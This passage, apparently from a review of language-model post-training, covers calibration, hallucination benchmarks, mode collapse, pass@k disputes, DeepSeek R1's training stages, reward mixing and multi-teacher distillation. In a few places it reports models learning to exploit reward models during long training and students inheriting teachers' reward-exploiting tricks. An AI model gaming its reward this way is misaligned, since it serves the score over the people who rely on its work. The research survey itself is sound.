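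A simple case shows why training on a score can have this effect. Suppose that, for a certain type of question, option A is right 60 per cent of the time and option B 40 per cent. A calibrated policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time, while a policy that always chooses A is right 60 per cent of the time. A right-or-wrong reward therefore moves the probability of choosing A towards 100 per cent, although A is right no more often than before. A reward model that favours the more likely option has the same effect, so neither kind of reward preserves this form of calibration.

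The model may still be able to report its uncertainty in words. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Less reliable probabilities therefore do not show that the model has lost all information about what it knows.

### How widely current models differ

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis that tests whether models guess when they lack knowledge. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and each has one short answer. Models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

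The main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is a penalty of 1 and so a threshold of 50 per cent. A separate *hallucination rate* gives the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{partly right}+\text{wrong}+\text{not attempted}}$$

Suppose two models each get 40 per cent of the questions right and none partly right. The first has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, so it answers 35.4 per cent of all questions wrongly and its main score is 4.6. The second has a rate of 11 per cent and scores 33.4. A model that never answers scores 0, and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

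The best models in late 2026 differ by about as much as these examples. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), reports rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

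These differences can't be attributed to the kind of reward, because the models also differ in training data, size and how long they reason before answering, and the benchmark does not vary any of these separately. Each model's rate also covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates come from different sets of questions. The low rates do show that a model can be capable without guessing often.

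### How preference training narrows answers

A model can avoid errors by saying only a few safe things. Kalai and colleagues mention theoretical results showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Researchers call a severe loss of range *mode collapse*.

Early evidence linked this loss to preference training. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a study by Kirk and colleagues, first released in 2023, found that such training concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred answers and reduces variety of meaning. The loss can carry over to people's own writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people who wrote essays with InstructGPT's help produced less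 varied content. In another 2024 experiment, AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

One explanation is bias in the labellers' choices. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argue that people favour familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, labellers tend to prefer the answers that a pretrained model finds more probable, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would learn the same bias, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

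The effect on the policy follows from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reward is the answer's real quality $u$ plus a bonus for typicality, $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose three jokes are equally good and start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A reward for quality alone leaves these unchanged, but the bonus raises the probability of the most likely joke even though it is no better than the others. With $\alpha=\beta$, the bonus squares the probabilities before they are scaled to add up to 1, giving 66, 24 and 11 per cent. With $\alpha=2\beta$, they become 78, 17 and 5 per cent.

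Zhang and colleagues propose using a prompt to restore variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. If this works, training has made the less typical jokes rare, but the model can still produce them.

The probabilities may not be the useful part of the prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original with a prompt that only asks for all the answers. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o's coverage with up to 100 answers was 77.6 per cent with the original prompt and 92.8 per cent with the simpler one. The gap was smaller for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which scored 89.3 per cent with the original and 92.4 per cent with the simpler prompt. These were lists of short answers, so the result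 may not apply to stories or jokes.

Fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models gave more varied answers than the target, and that supervised fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target from either direction. This finding concerns imitation, so it does not contradict the evidence about preference training.

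### Solving problems more often, but fewer of them

A hard problem may need an unusual method, so a narrow range of answers may do harm even when a question has one right answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of loss in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k, or success within $k$ attempts, before and after training with checked answers. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

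The trained models did better than the starting models with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In the team's own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

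Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt per problem but lower it with many. Suppose the starting model solves one problem on 30 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent, while the trained model solves the first on 90 per cent and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, the starting model averages 16 per cent and the trained model 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the starting model almost certainly solves both, for an average of 99.7 per cent, while the trained model stays at 50 per cent. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real results, where training increased both the number of problems with high success rates and the number the model never solved.

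One paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. On AIME 2024, the trained model could solve almost no problems that the starting model couldn't. The starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check used only two problems. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k for every k tested.

Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling more randomly from the trained model helped slightly but did not close the gap, so reduced randomness only partly explains it. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

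### Whether longer training expands the range

One reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 processor-hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The main obstacle was *entropy collapse*, in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations early in training. The answers in a group then become so similar that GRPO has little to compare.

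To counter this, the team sampled answers more randomly, allowed larger increases in the probability of rare tokens, and skipped prompts on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. They also kept a very small KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, which let that policy move further from its starting point without a growing penalty. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

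Those gains show that training can stay productive for a long time, but pass@1 cannot settle a dispute about performance over hundreds of attempts. A related 2025 study, ProRL, addresses that dispute more directly. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), it found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also reported a drop in pass@k.

The role of the KL penalty is also disputed. NVIDIA's team found that it helped maintain variety, but Yue and colleagues found that it lowered pass@128. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual form of the penalty keeps the policy within the range of the starting model. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. The paper proposes measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets the policy reach answers the starting model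 rarely gives.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues object to pass@k itself because a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. On AIME, a program that made 1,024 random guesses between 0 and 999 would find the right answer 64 per cent of the time.

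Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are both correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on easier problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

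A reward for the answer can also improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 30 per cent. If a fifth of the attempts are sound, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Sound attempts earn more than this on average and faulty ones earn less, so training favours sound reasoning. This calculation applies to each training problem separately and does not show that the model keeps its ability to solve other problems.

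A language model with eight billion parameters checked the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers inspected some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions themselves, for the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but they show that lucky guesses cannot explain all of the starting models' success. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

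The disagreement is therefore strongest for AIME, where the choice of measure reverses the result. The evidence that training narrows the range of answers is better for programming, which Wen, Liu and colleagues did not test. But their paper cites a 2025 study in which training improved pass@k on programming problems with up to 1,024 attempts, so training does not always narrow the range there either.

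### Paying for unusual solutions

Later researchers have tried to preserve variety by changing the reward. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Training it to imitate puzzle solutions raised pass@32 from 16 to 23 per cent, and reinforcement learning with checked answers raised it to 29 per cent.

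The second stage also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or go back to try another approach, though its chains of calculating and checking grew longer. The researchers then added a bonus for correct solutions to which the reference model assigned a low probability. This restored both behaviours and raised pass@32 to 36 per cent.

These results show that training with checked answers can raise pass@k while reducing the variety of reasoning. They do not refute Yue and colleagues, who often saw the starting model outperform the trained one only when given more than 32 attempts. The bonus is safer with a reliable check, since it would give extra reward to any unusual answer that a faulty verifier wrongly accepts.

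### Comparing the two kinds of loss

Studies of preference training mostly examine variety in style and content, such as how alike two essays are, while studies of training on checked answers mostly examine variety in methods and the number of problems a model can solve. A model can lose one kind of variety and keep the other. For example, it might solve a problem by three methods but explain them all in the same style. The results therefore can't be compared directly, and it is still unclear which kind of reward reduces variety more.

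A fair test would train the same model on the same prompts with each reward separately, as Yin and colleagues did for skills, and measure both kinds of variety. It would also have to keep the update rule the same, because the rule can change the results even when the reward doesn't. Xu and colleagues used the same tests as the verifier for GRPO and NOPO on CodeContests, and the share of problems solved within 512 attempts fell with GRPO but rose with NOPO.

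## How training pipelines combine the two

People use the same chatbot to solve equations and to write condolence letters, and no single reward suits both. A letter has no correct answer for a verifier to check, and a policy can learn to exploit a reward model during long training. Developers of general-purpose models therefore use both kinds of reward, and must decide when to apply each and how much weight to give it. One of the best-documented examples is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

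### A model trained only on checks

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with no subjective reward. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the team applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without an imitation stage. The reward was the sum of two rule-based parts with equal weight. One part rewarded accuracy, such as matching the reference answer or passing a set of tests, and the other rewarded putting the reasoning between two markers. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each.

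Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with one answer per question, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward did not require such self-checking, although the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning the model could draw on. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length.

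The pretraining data runs to July 2024, so it may include the AIME 2024 questions. However, memorised questions cannot explain R1-Zero's score of 88.1 per cent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after that date. DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model, scored 43.2 per cent on the same olympiad.

R1-Zero was a poor chatbot. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. It scored 24.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.6 on IFEval. The accuracy reward measured neither readability nor helpfulness, and the format reward checked only the markers.

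### The stages of R1

To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Imitation of readable reasoning.** The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3-Base then learned to imitate a few thousand of these examples.
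2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The rewards were rule-based, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Imitation on a larger scale.** The team sampled many solutions from the model produced by stage 2 and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again on the whole set.
4. **Reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward.** Reasoning prompts kept their rule-based rewards, while reward models scored general requests.

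The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If 30 of 200 words are in Chinese when the question is in English, the reward is 0.85. A program can count this exactly, but DeepSeek added the reward because people prefer to read reasoning in one language. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same. It slightly lowered programming scores, but DeepSeek used it anyway.

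The table gives scores in per cent for R1-Zero and for the model after each stage of R1.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
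| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Rule-based rewards in stage 2 restored most of the mathematical ability lost in the first imitation stage but hardly improved conversation. The last stage mainly improved conversation, adding 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard but less than two on AIME. R1 never regained R1-Zero's score on GPQA-Diamond, and it scored 78.8 on the Chinese olympiad, more than nine points below R1-Zero. Training the model to be pleasant to use may therefore have weakened its reasoning somewhat.

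The gains in conversation are partly circular, because the reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3, not people, had compared, using a prompt in the format of Arena-Hard's judging instructions. But R1 also did well with real users. In late January 2025, it tied for first place in a ranking that corrects for style on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models.

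### Why the reward models came last

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It says it kept reward models away from reasoning tasks because, in its experience, policies learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models in response takes more compute and complicates the pipeline.

The supporting evidence is a training run in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is a good reason to limit how long a model trains on that reward. It is weaker evidence against using trained models to judge reasoning in general, because this reward model had learned to recognise helpful replies, not correct programs. DeepSeek did use a trained model to judge some reasoning in stage 3, when DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with reference answers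 to select examples for imitation. A policy has less chance to exploit a judge that filters one batch of answers than one that scores every step of a long training run.

### Adding scores on different scales

In R1's final stage, the type of prompt determined whether rules or a reward model scored the answers. Some projects instead score each answer with both and add the results, so the reward with the wider range can dominate the total. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 from a verifier and 2 from a reward model, while a wrong but appealing answer gets 0 and 8. The totals are 3 and 8, so training favours the wrong answer. If the developer first divides the reward model's scores by ten, the totals become 1.2 and 0.8, and training favours the correct answer.

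*FLOORA* (2026) trained a small model for architectural design using a reward model, which could return any number, and checks on geometry and function, which returned values from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, the reward model's score grew large and the designs scored much lower on the checks. Moderate rescaling fixed this, but the strongest rescaling tested also lowered the designs' scores on the checks.

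GRPO normalises rewards only after adding them together, so it does not stop one from outweighing the other. It can also magnify a minor reward. If all 16 answers to an easy question in R1's training are correct, their accuracy rewards are identical, and the only remaining differences may be a percentage point or two in the language reward. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of the usual size.

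*GDPO* (2026) identifies another loss of information, which occurs even when the rewards' scales match. In an example with two answers per prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards, one answer to the first prompt fails both checks and the other passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. On the second prompt, one answer fails both and the other passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 for both prompts, although passing both checks is better than passing one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1 and +1 for the first prompt and −2 and +2 for the second. A final rescaling over the whole batch preserves the difference.

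*MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises rewards separately, and proves that multiplying any of them by a positive constant then has no effect. Developers therefore don't have to guess a divisor, as Yin and colleagues did when they divided their reward model's scores by 20. But separate normalisation, like GRPO's, can magnify noise in a reward model's scores. Two other methods use the order of scores instead of their size. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) replaces scores with rank-based values, which limits the effect of extreme scores. *G3PO* (2026) combines a check with a trained model's score in lexicographic order, so that one reward determines the ranking and the other only breaks ties.

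### One run, a sequence, or separate specialists

Even well-scaled rewards can conflict, because the gradients from two prompts can push the same parameter in opposite directions. If both prompts are in one batch, the changes partly cancel. If they are in separate training stages, the later stage can undo changes from the earlier one. Developers can instead train a separate copy of the model for each skill, which postpones the conflict until the copies are combined.

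Training in sequence is the simplest to manage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list three advantages in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*: later stages rarely damage earlier skills, developers can choose settings for each domain, and answers within a stage take similar amounts of time to write and check, so fewer processors sit idle. However, the team added a distillation step to recover skills that had declined during training. One conflict was between strict instruction following and RLHF, which fits the fall in IFEval scores that Bhaskar and colleagues saw when they trained on a reward model.

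Developers disagree on whether subjective or objective rewards should come first. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that R1's preference rewards were feasible only because earlier stages had made its reasoning robust. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* put RLHF first, followed by instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. The two views are compatible, because NVIDIA's model had imitated millions of reasoning solutions before RLHF began. Neither project reports a run with the order reversed, though sequential runs by Yin and colleagues suggest that order can affect conversation scores.

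Wang, Long and Tang (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, compared training one model on several domains with training separate specialists and merging them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train one specialist each in mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. They trained another copy on all four sets of prompts together. They tried several ways of merging the specialists' parameters. The best, Ties-merging, discards small changes to the parameters and combines the remaining changes that agree in direction.

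| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Merged specialists | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 55.8 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 51.0 | – | 59.4 | 60.0 |

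Mixed training did about as well as merging and used 2,166 processor-hours, 33.2 per cent of the 6,525 used to train the four specialists. Much of the saving came from running 400 training steps instead of the specialists' 800 (200 each). At the same rate, 800 mixed steps would have taken about 66 per cent of the specialists' processor-hours. The comparison slightly favours merging, because the team chose the merging method by its average score on the test benchmarks.

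The four domains interfered little with each other. Any two specialists had changed many of the same parameters, with an overlap of 0.43 to 0.49 compared with 0.18 for random changes, but the changes tended to point in similar directions. Merging the programming and mathematics specialists still lowered the score on one programming test to 52.0, from 55.4 for the programming specialist alone.

All four domains used verifiable rewards, so the study does not test whether a subjective reward conflicts with an objective one. Yin and colleagues came closer with their joint runs, where using a verifier for half of the prompts seemed to make the model somewhat worse at conversation.

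### Specialists that teach one model

In 2026 several developers adopted another way to combine specialists, called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The specialists become teachers for a single student model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that type of prompt supplies the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The phone maker Xiaomi introduced the method in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 309 billion parameters. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

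$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The second term is an ordinary advantage based on a score for the whole answer, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6. The first term is log 3, or +1.10, so training makes the token more probable. If the student's probability was 0.5 and the teacher's is 0.05, the term is −2.30.

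Distillation gives the student feedback on every token, whereas GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer. It also removes much of the difficulty of combining rewards on different scales. One teacher may have trained on unit tests and another on a judge's grades, but both provide probabilities, which are directly comparable. The student can still inherit a teacher's faults, including any tricks it learned for exploiting its reward. It can also be unclear which teacher to use for a request that needs two skills, such as a tactful explanation of a proof. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists such conflicts among the choices that developers have to make.

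Xiaomi trained specialist teachers for mathematics, general reasoning, safety, programming, search and tool use. Programs and a judge checked answers to verifiable tasks, while a judge with rubrics and reference answers graded helpfulness and safety. The table compares the student with the best teacher on half of the 12 benchmarks reported. On some tests, no specialist beat the student's starting version, so that version served as the best teacher.

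| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of the 12 benchmarks. This is a good result for one model, but it does not support Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain. The student kept less than a third of the teacher's lead in web search, and it got worse at creative writing, the most subjective test.

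DeepSeek has also changed its approach since R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. Xiaomi's formula uses only the token the student sampled, which makes the signal noisy. DeepSeek instead compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which it found more stable. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering tasks with four teachers, compares probabilities individually for the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and treats the rest as one group.

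DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the performance loss common in mixed training, but its report gives no direct comparison. In the smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues, a distilled student averaged 59.3 per cent, slightly less than mixed training. Distillation may have a larger advantage when there are more domains or some rewards are subjective, but that experiment did not test either condition.

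### How DeepSeek V4 scores open-ended answers

R1's reward models each returned a single number. For V4, DeepSeek replaced such models on hard-to-verify tasks with a *generative reward model*, which reasons in writing before it grades an answer against a rubric. The policy serves as its own reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to grade. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to the grading.

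Because the judge and the policy share one network, the judge can improve along with the policy, but the two may also share blind spots, so the judge may give high grades to the policy's mistakes. V4's size and its training as a judge may protect it from the collapse that Plesner and colleagues saw in a small self-grading model, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes the scoring as "highly robust" without an experiment comparing it with a separate judge.

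### The growing share of compute

Reinforcement learning was once a small addition to pretraining. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December 2026, Lambert compares how many processor-hours pretraining and reinforcement learning took for three open models.

| Model | Pretraining (million hours) | Reinforcement learning (million hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 0.05 |
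| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 |

The Inkling ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines did not say how many processors it used for pretraining. Processor-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, since processors do less arithmetic per hour while a model is writing answers. But the change since R1 is too large for these uncertainties to explain. More compute also means longer optimisation, which makes flaws in the reward matter more.

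For closed developers, Lambert relies on estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm estimates that post-training, including reinforcement learning, accounts for 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and 55 per cent in late 2026. Pretraining's share falls from 67 to 7 per cent over the same period.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders do not know how many prompts have checkable answers, which judges or reward models score the others, how the developers weight the scores, or in what order they train. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that use multi-teacher distillation, but gives no source in the lecture. In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI disclosed that it had added a reward based on user ratings, but not how much weight that reward had.

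Published compute figures do not separate the two kinds of reward, even for open models, though R1's figures allow a partial breakdown. R1-Zero used 101,000 processor-hours, all with rule-based rewards. R1's own training used another 41,000, with preference rewards only in the last 400 steps.
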